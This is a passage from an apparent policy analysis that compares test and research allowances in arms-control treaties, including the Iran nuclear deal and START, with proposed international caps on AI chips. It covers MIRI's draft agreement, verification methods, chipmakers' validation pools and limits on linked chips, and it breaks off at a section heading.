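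The deal is very detailed, but its published text gives no figure for an "intermediate cascade", which leaves one gap in the table. In May 2019 the agency reported that Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6 centrifuges and was testing 10 of them with uranium. The deal allowed tests of up to 30, but not until years later. Whether this violated the deal was disputed. It depended on how many machines an intermediate cascade could have, and on whether machines that were installed but not yet running with uranium counted.

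### The same count, six times the output

Centrifuge capacity is measured in separative work units (SWU) per year. An IR-1 has a capacity of roughly 0.9. Estimates for the IR-6 vary, but about 6 is reasonable. Producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU.

For 5,060 IR-1 machines, the time needed is

$$\frac{5{,}000}{5{,}060 \times 0.9} \approx 1.1\ \text{years}.$$

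For the same number of IR-6 machines, it is

$$\frac{5{,}000}{5{,}060 \times 6} \approx 0.16\ \text{years},$$

or about two months. A limit that counted only centrifuges would have treated the two plants as equal. The deal prevented this by restricting the working plant to IR-1 machines.

The research limits could not fully prevent Iran from gaining knowledge. Thirty IR-6 centrifuges have the capacity of about 200 IR-1s, which is small next to a plant of 5,060 IR-1s. But the tests taught Iranian engineers how to build a better machine, and they could apply that knowledge to thousands of centrifuges once the limits ended. The ABM Treaty's cap on test launchers had a similar weakness, which is hard to avoid because learning is the reason for allowing the research. Research allowances for AI chips would have the same problem, because chip performance also rises from one generation to the next.

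### After 2018

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about another year, then began to exceed them in steps. In September 2019 it announced that it would no longer observe the limits on research. Within weeks it was collecting enriched uranium from its research cascades, and by November it had reinstalled two cascades of 164 advanced centrifuges each at the pilot plant. Iran could reinstall these machines so quickly partly because the deal had required it to remove and store them, not destroy them.

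Iran later installed thousands of advanced centrifuges in its production plants and enriched uranium to 60 percent. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms at that level, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It is unclear how much of this progress came from the research that the deal had allowed, because Iran had tested large cascades of the IR-2m and IR-4 before 2015 and worked without limits from late 2019. The permitted tests probably saved it some time with the IR-6.

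Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025. In September, after Britain, France and Germany had declared Iran in serious breach, the United Nations sanctions that the deal had lifted came back into effect. Iran, Russia and China reject the return of sanctions and say that the Security Council resolution behind the deal expired on 18 October 2025. By the end of 2025, neither side treated the research limits as in force.

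The Iranian case is weak evidence for or against caps. Iran kept broadly to its research limits for more than three years, while inspectors had unusually good access and the deal promised relief from sanctions. It abandoned the limits after the United States stopped providing that relief. More precise limits on IR-6 machines would not have changed this.

### What a number adds to a purpose

Comparing the treaties directly would be misleading. The chemical treaty has both a cap and inspectors, and the mine treaty has neither, so the idle mines could be a result of the missing cap, the missing inspections or both. A stock of mines is also less alarming than a stock of sarin, so governments have less reason to argue about it. The Iranian deal covered one country that was under heavy pressure from several others. No treaty has had the same allowance both with and without a cap.

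The treaty texts still show that a numerical cap makes a complaint much easier to prove, provided that somebody can count the items. The complaining state has to prove only how many items the other state has, whereas under a rule that limits stocks only by purpose, it has to prove how many the other state needs.

If the Mine Ban Treaty had capped each state's retained stock at 1,000 mines, around 30 states would have had to destroy some. If the remaining 35 or so had kept what they had, the total could not have exceeded about 65,000. But a state with 300 mines might have treated 1,000 as acceptable and stopped asking whether it needed the 300. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this on paper by requiring stocks under its cap to pass a purpose test as well, but it gives inspectors at the largest facility little role in applying that test.

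A numerical limit also needs a unit that means the same thing over time. Mines meet this test, and so do kilograms of sarin, since a kilogram made today is no deadlier than one made in 1997. However, the Chemical Weapons Convention's single limit counts a kilogram of mustard gas the same as a kilogram of a far more lethal nerve agent. Centrifuges are a poor unit because the next model may enrich several times as much uranium. The Iran nuclear deal addressed this by naming every type it allowed, which works only as long as negotiators know what types will exist.

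## What do proposed AI chip limits say about testing and development?

As of early December 2026, no treaty limits how many AI chips a country or company may hold. Governments have made softer commitments. In November, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains, which covers theft, smuggling and infrastructure security (VOA, *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi, meeting in Shenzhen that month, agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions made with AI. Neither side had explained how this would work, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

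An American export rule of 16 November 2026 requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that would give companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing than about 750 H100s provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, so the rule already has an exemption based on use. But this is one country's trade law, so one has to look at proposals for terms that two rivals might both accept.

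### A draft that registers chips and limits training

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward AI much more capable than people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted fifteen articles with commentary. They call their numbers best guesses and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement.

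The draft would require each state to declare every *covered chip cluster*, a group of AI chips in one place or networked together that totals more than 16 H100-equivalents. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. States would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. They would then update the register at least every 90 days. Owners could keep their chips and continue to run existing models under monitoring. The draft sets no overall ceiling on chips. The closest provision would let the agreement's council, at first only the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year.

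The firm limits apply to training:

| Subject | Rule in the MIRI draft | Room for testing or development |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Ban above $10^{24}$ FLOP; inspectors must approve runs above $10^{22}$ | Exceptions for activities that the agreement's technical body considers safe |
| Further training of models that predate the agreement | Ban above $10^{23}$ FLOP | The clause on exceptions does not mention this limit |
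| Clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | Declaration and monitoring | No separate terms for chipmakers or testers |
| Better training methods and better chips | Restrictions, up to a complete ban | Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, stays free |
| Evaluations of new models | The technical body may require them | Its officials run them at its own facilities or in monitored clusters |

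The threshold of 16 follows from the training limits. At half their rated speed in an 8-bit number format, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of $10^{24}$. On the same assumptions, 1,000 H100s would reach the banned level in less than 12 days, and 100,000 in under three hours.

A small test allowance matters more for AI chips than for missiles. A test pool of 1,000 H100-equivalents would be about 0.005 percent of the world's AI computing power, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, puts at around 20 million H100-equivalents. An allowance for the same share of missiles would not affect the balance between two states. Under the MIRI draft, however, that share of computing power is enough for a prohibited training run, because the limit applies to each run and not to a country's total.

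### Exceptions without a number

Article IV lets the technical body authorise exceptions for "safety evaluations", self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its director considers safe. The United States or China could veto any exception. An exception can permit a training run above $10^{24}$ FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption that inspectors will approve a smaller one. The article does not limit the number of exceptions or the total FLOP they could use. Like the Mine Ban Treaty's allowance for training mines, these exceptions depend on purpose, but an outside body would decide what qualifies, which should make them harder to abuse.

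Evaluations probably need an exception from a limit on training because testers sometimes train a model further to find out what a determined user could get it to do. Running a model does not count as training, so that alone would not require an exception.

The articles make no provision for sample boards or for chips that a chipmaker keeps for testing. A chipmaker's laboratory with more than 16 H100-equivalents would therefore be an ordinary covered cluster. Monitoring would cover each new chip from fabrication, through testing and packaging, to installation in a declared cluster. Faulty chips would count as working ones until the technical body certified their destruction, so a chipmaker could not leave rejects off the register. Developers could keep a few sample boards outside declared facilities, but if the new chip were equivalent to five H100s (a hypothetical figure), they could keep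 only three in one place.

Chipmakers might not need a large validation pool under this agreement, because Article VIII restricts the design of faster or more efficient AI chips and advances in manufacturing them. A research division would classify each restricted activity as *controlled*, which means states must monitor it, or *prohibited*. If the division prohibited new designs, chipmakers would need test chips only to check production of existing designs. START II's ban on test launchers for multiple-warhead missiles followed the same reasoning.

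The MIRI draft also sets no national limit on the total capacity of clusters below the threshold. A thousand laboratories with 16 H100-equivalents each could therefore hold 16,000 between them, whereas the Chemical Weapons Convention counts even the undeclared output of small laboratories toward a national limit of one tonne. The draft would prohibit a state from creating such laboratories by breaking up a larger cluster, or from networking them for one training run, but violations might go unnoticed.

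A state that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable all its covered clusters, with no exception for test equipment. On paper this is much stricter than the Mine Ban Treaty, which Finland left while keeping its training mines. Scher and colleagues concede that such terms are hard to enforce, and point out that sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme after the country left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

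### What inspectors could see

Most other recent work is about how to verify an agreement, whatever its limits. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, describes six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and interviews with staff. It leaves open which rules would be effective, but one of its examples would require developers to regularly test their leading models for risks to international security. A treaty with both this rule and a tight limit on chips would have to leave enough computing power for the tests.

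The RAND methods are for activities that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, and Baker and colleagues caution that they may not work for smaller ones. Power meters, for example, could miss a small job because its power use falls within their margin of error. A validation pool of a few hundred chips is well below the scale these methods are for, so inspectors would probably have to count the chips one by one, as they counted missiles.

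In large data centres, inspectors would check that declared activities account for all the computing that the chips could have done. If a company left out its tests because they were exempt, the declared total would fall short, and inspectors could not tell the tests from a hidden training run. This alone would be a good reason to require companies to declare exempt computing.

Work that the owner wants to keep secret is harder to declare. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, examined five families of possible agreements in *Verification for International AI Governance*. They wrote that an ideal scheme would prove that each side is following the rules without revealing either side's secrets. In *AI Verification*, Harack (2026) argued that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing the secrets of states or companies. Chipmakers would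 need convincing, because unreleased chips are among their most valuable secrets.

### Is development the thing to limit?

Missile treaties could exempt testing fairly easily because they were mainly meant to limit finished forces. MIRI's draft is meant to limit development itself, so any exemption for research is controversial.

The best argument for protecting research is that a halt might never end without it. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions that include years of success in solving problems of *alignment*, or getting AI systems to reliably pursue the goals people intend. Researchers need chips for this work, and Scher and colleagues expect the hardest problems to appear only in more capable systems. If they are right, researchers limited to today's models could spend decades on the easier problems. Some AI companies hope to shorten the work by having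 AI systems do much of it, which was the goal of a former team at OpenAI and is a focus of one at Anthropic.

Scher and colleagues reply that the first systems able to automate this research might be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones might be too dangerous to rely on. They want to avoid the risk of building more capable systems in order to study them. Their draft would still let researchers use existing models and do moderately sized training runs under supervision, using approved methods.

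They argue for restricting development mainly because the computing needed to train a model to a given level has fallen about threefold each year as methods have improved. If this continued for four years, a result that now takes 16 H100s two years would take the same chips about nine days. A single discovery can also bring years of progress at once. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the computing needed about sevenfold. A treaty that limited only chips would require monitoring smaller and smaller groups of them, and eventually home computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also lists algorithmic progress among the factors that could make verification much harder.

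One could answer that research restrictions are the least enforceable part of the draft. Scher and colleagues admit that a project on a new approach might involve only a few researchers with ordinary hardware, and that foreign intelligence could miss it. Declared research in known laboratories would at least be visible. But Iranian engineers learned from centrifuge tests while inspectors were watching, and better training methods are easier to copy than centrifuges.

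How much research an agreement should allow depends on its purpose. Two states that want to keep a balance between them, as under START, can give each other equal research allowances at little risk. But a broad allowance works against an agreement meant to prevent anyone from building a certain kind of system, so only narrow exemptions make sense there.

### How AI companies divide their computing

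If chips used for development were exempt from a ceiling, the number it still covered would depend on how companies use their chips. The best public figures are for OpenAI in 2024. According to press reports compiled by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent $3 billion on computing for training, $1 billion on research computing and $1.8 billion on running models for users. The research figure spreads a larger cost over several years, which is probably why Epoch AI elsewhere gives a total of about $5 billion for research and development. By either estimate, development took roughly 70 percent of OpenAI's computing budget.

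According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's computing that year went to experiments rather than to serving users or to final training runs, which produce the models a company releases. Epoch AI found that final training runs were also a small share of research and development spending on computing at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai.

These are shares of spending. Shares of FLOP would differ somewhat, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more than final training runs do. Spending is the more useful measure for a ceiling on chips, since idle chips count toward the ceiling too.

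The share for development may have fallen since. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion, and the $9 billion OpenAI was projected to spend on research and development would be a little over half of it. This is only a rough check, because the two figures may not cover the same things. A similar breakdown for 2026 does not seem to be public for any of the leading American companies.

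A hypothetical company has a million H100-equivalents but is subject to a ceiling of 500,000. It uses 70 percent of the million for development, and final training runs take a tenth of that share.

| What the treaty exempts | Exempt | Counted | Must the company cut? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1,000,000 | Yes, by 500,000 |
| A fixed pool of 10,000 for named tests | 10,000 | 990,000 | Yes, by 490,000 |
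| Experiments, but not final training runs | 630,000 | 370,000 | No |
| All development | 700,000 | 300,000 | No |

With a general exemption, the company would not have to give up any chips, and it could add any number for development. Even if development took only 54 percent of its computing, the other 460,000 H100-equivalents would count toward the limit and the company would still comply. Exempting experiments alone would be nearly as generous. By comparison, the test and training equipment that START I allowed outside its overall ceiling totaled about a tenth of that ceiling.

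A company could also blur the line between development and serving users. The same model, on the same chips, can answer customers or write training material for the next model. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for a MIRI fellowship, found that using models to write training material is rapidly becoming cheaper. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of performance has been falling by a factor of about 73 a year. He could not tell from public data whether companies were already using this method to produce steadily better models. If a treaty exempted development, a company would have a reason to describe serving customers as producing training data.

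Running a model for longer can also partly replace training. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, models trained with a tenth as much computing had to generate about 14 times as much text to reach the same score on a test of scientific knowledge. The gains eventually level off, so training still matters, but developers can use computing labelled as "evaluation" or "service" to gain some of the performance that a training limit would otherwise prevent.

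A national ceiling that exempted development would still cover many chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only about 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Many other chip owners probably do much less development. The ceiling would then mostly limit businesses that run existing models, while the leading companies' research, which MIRI most wants to restrict, could keep growing.

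## Could chipmakers' validation chips be capped and kept at named sites?

A fixed pool for named tests would exempt far fewer chips than a general exemption for development, but its size is hard to set. Most tests on a new AI chip need a few hundred chips or fewer, but the final tests connect thousands, sometimes only for minutes.

| Stage | Who holds the chips | Where | For how long | Roughly how many |
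|---|---|---|---|---|
| First power-up | Chip designer | Its own laboratory | Days to weeks | Tens (guess) |
| Electrical measurement | Designer, manufacturer or test contractor | Laboratories and test houses | Weeks to months | At least 30, probably hundreds |
| Reliability qualification | Designer or test contractor | Test ovens | Six weeks for the main test | About 500 |
| Software work | Designer | Laboratories and data centres | From months before release to years after | Hundreds to thousands (guess) |
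| Server and rack testing | Designer, server makers and cloud companies | Factories and laboratories | Months | Hundreds to a few thousand (guess) |
| Tests of connected clusters | Designer or a cloud company | Data centres | Minutes to weeks | About 3,600 to 10,800 in documented runs |

Chipmakers publish little about several of these stages, so the guesses are based on the size of the equipment. The stages also overlap, and one chip can be used in several.

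### First power-up and electrical measurement

Nvidia and most other AI chip companies design their chips but have other companies make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. The first finished parts go to the designer's laboratory, where engineers, who have usually rehearsed with simulations, switch one on to see whether it works. According to *Maia 200*, Microsoft's post introducing its own AI chip, the chip was running AI models within days of the first packaged part's arrival, and the first rack reached a data centre in less than half the time that comparable programmes took. The post doesn't give the number of months.

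A tight cap on test chips would push more work into simulation. Microsoft's reported success with early simulation of the chip, network and software together suggests that makers could do more of this. But simulation cannot reveal manufacturing faults, so every maker would still need physical chips to test.

Engineers then measure how the chip behaves at different voltages, temperatures and clock speeds. Chips of the same design vary slightly, so engineers must test enough of them to choose a speed that nearly all can sustain. Meta ran ten tests on each of about 3,000 of its MTIA 2i chips, at three clock speeds, before it raised the speed by 23 percent, from 1.1 to 1.35 gigahertz. With far fewer chips, Meta would have had to accept more uncertainty or forgo the increase.

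### Why 231 parts?

*Stress-Test-Driven Qualification of Integrated Circuits* (2018), a standard from JEDEC, the chip industry's main standards body, sets out the usual tests and sample sizes for reliability qualification. In the main test, a maker runs 231 chips, 77 from each of three production lots, for 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at the highest rated voltage and an internal temperature of at least 125 °C. None may fail. NASA workshop slides (2023) give the same sample size and duration for an edition older than the 2018 one. The standard now also has a 2025 edition.

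The number comes from statistics. If 1 percent of all chips were defective, the chance of drawing 231 good ones would be

$$0.99^{231} \approx 0.098,$$

or just under 10 percent. A maker that sees no failures can therefore be about 90 percent confident that no more than 1 percent of its chips would fail the test. The heat stands in for years of use. For a typical kind of failure, the standard treats 1,000 hours at 125 °C as equal to about nine years at 55 °C, although other kinds speed up much less.

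Other tests use up more chips:

| Test | Chips |
|---|---|
| Operation in heat | 231 |
| Storage in heat | 75 |
| Humidity | 75 |
| Repeated heating and cooling | 75 |
| Operation in cold | 32 |
| Static electricity, radiation, solder and similar tests | 17 |
| Total | 505 |

A maker can often use fewer chips. The standard allows a third of the usual sample for a "single unique and expensive component", which would reduce the sample from 231 to 77. It also allows a single lot for a new chip in a family that has already qualified.

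The exception is the test for early failures. A maker has to test 229 chips without a failure to show that no more than 4,000 per million fail early in their service, and 9,163 to show a rate of 100 per million. At the roughly $31,000 that an H100 cost in 2025, 9,163 chips would be worth nearly $290 million, so a maker would be unlikely to set them aside just for this test. The test lasts a week at most and JEDEC classes it as nondestructive, so a company could probably run it on chips already on their way to customers.

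Qualification chips are probably the easiest to exempt from a ceiling. During the main test they sit in ovens and run test patterns, usually not linked to one another, so they can't train a model. The test ages them by the equivalent of several years, and the standard bars their use in further stress tests. Chipmakers would therefore lose little if an agreement required them to destroy the chips, as long as engineers could first examine the ones that failed.

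### Software, servers and racks

Software work has no standard sample of chips. Engineers write the programs that translate an AI model into instructions for the chip, and keep improving those programs long after the chip's release. In 2026 Nvidia reported that software changes alone had raised the training speed of its GB300 chips on one large model by about 30 percent in three months. Ending the exemption on the day a chip went on sale would therefore exclude useful work, although by then the maker could do that work on chips that count toward the ceiling.

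Server testing involves other companies. Engineers deliberately break or disconnect parts and check that the system finds the fault, isolates it and recovers. *Automated Hardware Validation Test Plan Generation for Large Scale AI Datacenter Platforms* (2026) describes this as the main check a platform must pass between its engineering release and use in a data centre. A platform can have hundreds of kinds of replaceable parts, and writing the first test plan can take weeks. Companies that once spent several years on qualification now expect to finish in months. An inspection procedure that added a few weeks would now cause a significant delay, though it would have mattered little under the old schedule.

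The number of chips depends on the size of the complete system. Nvidia connects 72 of its AI chips (GPUs) in one rack. CRN's *Microsoft Takes On AWS, Google And Nvidia With Maia 200 AI Chip* gives a maximum of 144 chips for Amazon's Trainium3 system and 9,216 for a pod of Google's seventh-generation TPUs. Microsoft's Maia 200 can work in clusters of up to 6,144.

A cap of 1,000 chips per company would cover thirteen of Nvidia's racks or six of Amazon's largest Trainium3 systems, but only about a ninth of one Google pod. Google could not test a full-size system under that cap, so it would probably object to a flat number. A cap measured in complete systems would instead reward companies for designing larger ones.

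### Nvidia's own clusters

Nvidia also builds large clusters for its own engineers. In HPCwire's *Nvidia Announces Eos Supercomputer* (2022), the company said it would use one called Eos for AI development, product software and research in fields such as climate science. Charlie Boyle, an Nvidia vice president, added that customers would benefit because Nvidia would have an exact copy of what they were building. He later said in *NVIDIA Eos Revealed* that Eos had 576 systems. Each holds eight H100s, for a total of 4,608.

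Eos was thus both a test cluster and a development cluster. The dispute over the silos at Fort Greely also concerned a site with two purposes, and an exemption for clusters "used for testing" would invite the same argument.

In November 2023, a larger sister machine with 10,752 H100s ran the MLPerf training benchmark, an industry test of how quickly a system trains a model to a set standard. Nvidia had used 3,584 chips in June of that year. Nvidia's *Acing the Test* reports that three times as many chips gave 2.8 times the performance. Engineers cannot get this kind of result from a small pool, because they have to connect the chips to find out how much speed is lost in the network.

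The larger machine was apparently not on Nvidia's premises. The Next Platform, a trade publication, links it to CoreWeave, a cloud company that buys Nvidia's chips and also has Nvidia as a customer.

In the June 2026 round of MLPerf, Nvidia's cloud partners ran up to 8,192 of its Blackwell GPUs in their own data centres. The fastest run at that size trained a version of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, in 2.02 minutes. Nvidia's technical post credits the run to GB300 systems, while its *MLPerf Benchmarks* page credits the older GB200. At the GB300's measured speed, the run used about $1.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, a sixth of the level at which MIRI's draft agreement would require approval for a training run. If the cluster had kept going, it would have reached $10^{24}$ FLOP, the level at which the draft bans training, in about 21 hours.

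Nvidia doesn't appear to publish how many chips it now uses for testing, but it is renting much more computing capacity. ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías y eleva sus compromisos* (2026) reports that its commitments for cloud services and data centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in one quarter. This capacity supports chip design and testing, the company's own AI models and its software for self-driving cars. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia financial results for Q226 FY27* quotes the finance chief, Colette Kress, saying the same, and adds that some of the coming leases run for up to 20 years. The totals don't show what share is for testing. Because Nvidia also develops AI, an agreement could not simply exempt everything it uses for research.

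### A year on 1,000 chips

Suppose a chipmaker keeps 1,000 chips as fast as Nvidia's B200, which has a rated speed of about $2.25 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second in the 16-bit format. If someone used them to train a model for a year (31.5 million seconds) at 40 percent of that speed, they would perform

$$1{,}000 \times 2.25 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 3.15 \times 10^{7} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{25}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

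Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about $2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The pool could match that in less than nine months. The leading companies now train far more capable models, but methods have also improved. If the computing needed for a given result has fallen by a factor of three each year, $2.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP can now achieve about what 80 times that amount could four years ago.

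The assumed speed may also be too low for the newest chips. In the DeepSeek-V3 tests, each GB300 sustained about $1.65 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second, partly because Nvidia did some of the work in an 8-bit format, which is faster. At that pace, 1,000 of them would perform $5.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in a year, though a real run would lose some time to breakdowns. Nvidia gives a peak of $15 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP per second for the same generation in a 4-bit format, so an agreement would have to specify the number format before it could set a cap in H100-equivalents.

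The next table uses the B200's speed and 40 percent utilisation throughout.

| Size of pool | Comparable test | Time to reach MIRI's proposed ban ($10^{24}$ FLOP) | Time to reach the GPT-4 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 231 | Main reliability test | 56 days | 3 years |
| 1,000 | About 14 Nvidia racks | 13 days | 8½ months |
| 3,000 | Meta's study of clock speeds | 4 days | 12 weeks |
| 8,192 | Largest runs in MLPerf's June 2026 round | 38 hours | 1 month |

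If an agreement bans large training runs, a cap on the number of test chips is not enough by itself. Someone who connected even the 231 chips from the reliability test could break the ban within two months, if the chips worked.

### Laboratories as test ranges

START I could define a test launcher by its location because each side had only a few test ranges. A chipmaker's main laboratories are similar in some ways. They stay in one place, have guards and locked rooms, and already keep records of unreleased chips. If an agreement named the permitted laboratories, an undeclared rack of test chips anywhere else would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to work out what it was for.

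Manufacturing is harder to fit under a cap with named sites. TSMC makes most of the leading AI chips in Taiwan, the main memory suppliers are in South Korea and the United States, and other companies assemble the servers in several more countries. Every chip is tested during production, so the factories hold many more chips under test than the designer's laboratory does. It would make sense to treat the factories' chips as goods in production and track them to their destination, as MIRI's draft proposes. The validation pool would then include only chips that the chipmaker keeps.

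Validation chips can look the same as chips for sale. JEDEC requires qualification samples to come from the same site and process as the chips for sale, so a late test chip is an ordinary product that the maker has decided not to sell. Inspectors would have to rely on serial numbers and records to tell them apart.

Some of the permitted sites would also be in countries outside the agreement. New START had this problem on a small scale with the test range at Leninsk in Kazakhstan. A treaty between the United States and China would have it at many more sites, unless Taiwan, South Korea and others agreed to let inspectors in.

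Rented clusters also make test chips harder to keep separate. Kress said in Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company does not own a cloud, so its largest tests may take place in buildings full of other companies' chips. The test chips could be put on a separate network with no connection to the rest of the building. A minimum distance, like the one START I set between test ranges and missile bases, would not help because data can cross a continent in a fraction of a second.

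Companies that design chips for their own use would find this separation awkward, because the last stage of testing a chip may be little different from starting to use it. Microsoft installed its Maia 200 chip in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa, to serve OpenAI's models to customers. It also planned for its own AI researchers to use the chip to produce training data.

An agreement would therefore need to state when a new chip begins to count. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026), large cloud companies took about a month to bring Nvidia's newest systems, Vera Rubin, into production. An exemption for that month would cover far more chips than any laboratory's pool contains.

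Figures from Nvidia's earnings call give a very rough estimate of how many chips customers receive. The company expects about $40 billion in revenue from each gigawatt of Vera Rubin capacity, so its first-quarter sales of nearly $20 billion would be about half a gigawatt. It also said a 4.25-gigawatt site could hold about 1.5 million GPUs. At that ratio, customers received around 175,000 chips in the quarter, or almost 60,000 a month. If each month's deliveries stayed exempt until the next month, those 60,000 chips could match the GPT-4 estimate in less than five days, even at the slower speed of a B200. Counting chips from delivery would be safer.

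### Can a test chip be disabled?

START I required mobile training launchers to be unable to launch a missile, but crews could still learn to drive, raise and maintain them. A chipmaker could do something similar by permanently switching off part of a chip or locking it at a low clock speed. Such chips might be good enough to teach technicians how to assemble a rack or replace a part, but they would be much less useful for validation.

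Heat and power are the clearest problem. A chip running at a tenth of its speed draws less power, so the test would show little about whether the cooling works or the power supply can handle a sudden rise in load. Engineers could imitate some of this with electric heaters, but a slowed chip would not reveal errors that appear only when signals travel through it at full speed. JEDEC says the test in cold conditions should run at the chip's maximum frequency.

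Some faults appear only under heavy load. In 2024 Meta found that about 1 percent of the servers in a stress test lost contact with an MTIA 2i chip when engineers ran the chips at full load under certain conditions. The cause was a deadlock, in which several components each waited for another to finish, and it might never have appeared on a slower chip.

The case also shows that a pool would have to be large to catch rare faults. Engineers need to test about 230 servers to have a 90 percent chance of seeing a fault that affects 1 percent of them. With 24 chips in each server, as Meta had, that is about 5,500 chips. A similar problem affected only about 0.1 percent of servers in ordinary use that ran certain models, and at that rate the same calculation gives about 55,000 chips.

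No test allowance is likely to be that generous, but it may not need to be. Meta was already using these chips when it found the deadlock, and it fixed it with a software update. The *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation* (2026) notes that factory tests already miss significant numbers of defective chips, and suggests finding them in data centres by looking for patterns in how machines behave. Data centre chips would count toward the ceiling anyway, so their owners could keep looking for faults without an exemption.

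A test launcher also had to work, but a missile test uses up the missile. A chip remains after a test, and if the test consisted of training a model, the model may remain too.

### Limits on links, hours and stay

An agreement could leave the chips intact and restrict how the maker uses them. Each restriction would rule out some legitimate tests.

| Restriction | What it would hinder | What engineers could no longer test |
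|---|---|---|
| No links beyond one server | Training one model on many chips | Racks, networks and the software that divides work among chips |
| A yearly limit on hours for linked chips | Long training runs | Faults that appear only after weeks of continuous running |
| A maximum stay at the site | Building up a reserve of test chips | Ageing over several years, and new software on old chips |
| Meaningless data, or deletion of the trained model | Getting a useful model out of a test | With meaningless data, whether a model learns properly on the new chip |

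Limiting the links between chips seems the most useful restriction. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, so 1,000 chips on separate test benches are much less dangerous than 1,000 in a cluster. Researchers are finding ways to train with less communication, which will weaken this protection over time. For now, the limit would hardly hinder engineers in the first three stages, because they mostly work on one chip or one server at a time. Inspectors could check it by looking for network cables and switches. An owner could put the cables back within days, but a large cluster would also need many switches, which the agreement could keep off the site.

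A limit on running time would suit the later stages. It would have to cap the yearly total, because engineers can save a partly trained model and resume the next day. Suppose each chipmaker could use 10,000 linked chip-days a year, where one chip-day is one chip running for a day. At the B200's speed and 40 percent utilisation, this is about $7.8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, just below the threshold of MIRI's proposed ban. That would be enough for about 870 benchmark runs like the two-minute one in June, not counting preparation. But 8,192 chips would use up the allowance in 29 hours, which is too short to learn whether a cluster stays reliable for a month. At the speed Nvidia measured for the GB300, 10,000 chip-days would exceed the threshold, so the allowance should be lower or set in FLOP.

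A limit on how long each chip could stay would do more harm. A 90-day limit would leave time for the main reliability test, which takes six weeks, but software engineers need old chips for years. Meta prepares new versions of its chips' basic software three times a day and stress-tests each one.

The last restriction in the table resembles the Iran nuclear deal's rule against collecting enriched uranium from research centrifuges. A chipmaker could train on random data, which is enough for many speed tests, or delete the model after a test that needs real data. Deletion is harder to verify than the welded pipes at Natanz because a copy of the model would be easy to store. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion internal numbers, at one byte each, would fit on a single large drive. Requiring random data is therefore better wherever the test allows it.

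These restrictions would work best together. Each chipmaker could have a small exempt pool, perhaps a thousand chips, kept at named laboratories, with none linked beyond a single server. Racks and clusters would count toward the ceiling even during tests, as mobile launchers visiting test ranges did under START I, and any limits on training would still apply to them. The large MLPerf runs of 2026 took place in cloud companies' data centres, so these rules would probably change little for a design already in wide use.

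Before a new design could be tested at scale, someone would have to make room for it under the ceiling. A cluster of 8,192 B200s is about 18,400 H100-equivalents, so a cloud company with a limit of 500,000 would give up less than 4 percent of its capacity during the test. A chip start-up with no data centres would have to find a customer willing to make that room before anyone knew whether the chip worked at scale.

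## Could sample boards for developers be capped and located?

A chipmaker can keep its validation chips in its own laboratories, but it has to send sample boards to other companies. Programmers need the new chip to adapt their software to it. Server makers have to check that the board fits and stays cool, and large customers want to run their own models on it before they order thousands. Sample boards are therefore harder to confine than the test launchers under START I, which could stay at test ranges because engineers could do nearly all their work there.

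Samples often go first to large buyers. Huawei reportedly sent samples of its Ascend 910C chip to Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, all major customers of Nvidia, according to TechPowerUp's *News Posts matching #Huawei*.

*Developer kits* differ from sample boards because they are finished products that anyone can buy and keep, such as the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small desktop computer for AI programmers. A sample board carries a chip that may still have faults, and the maker chooses who gets it. An agreement has little reason to exempt developer kits, since the maker sells them like any other product and each one adds very little to a total in H100-equivalents.

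### How many boards do chipmakers hand out?

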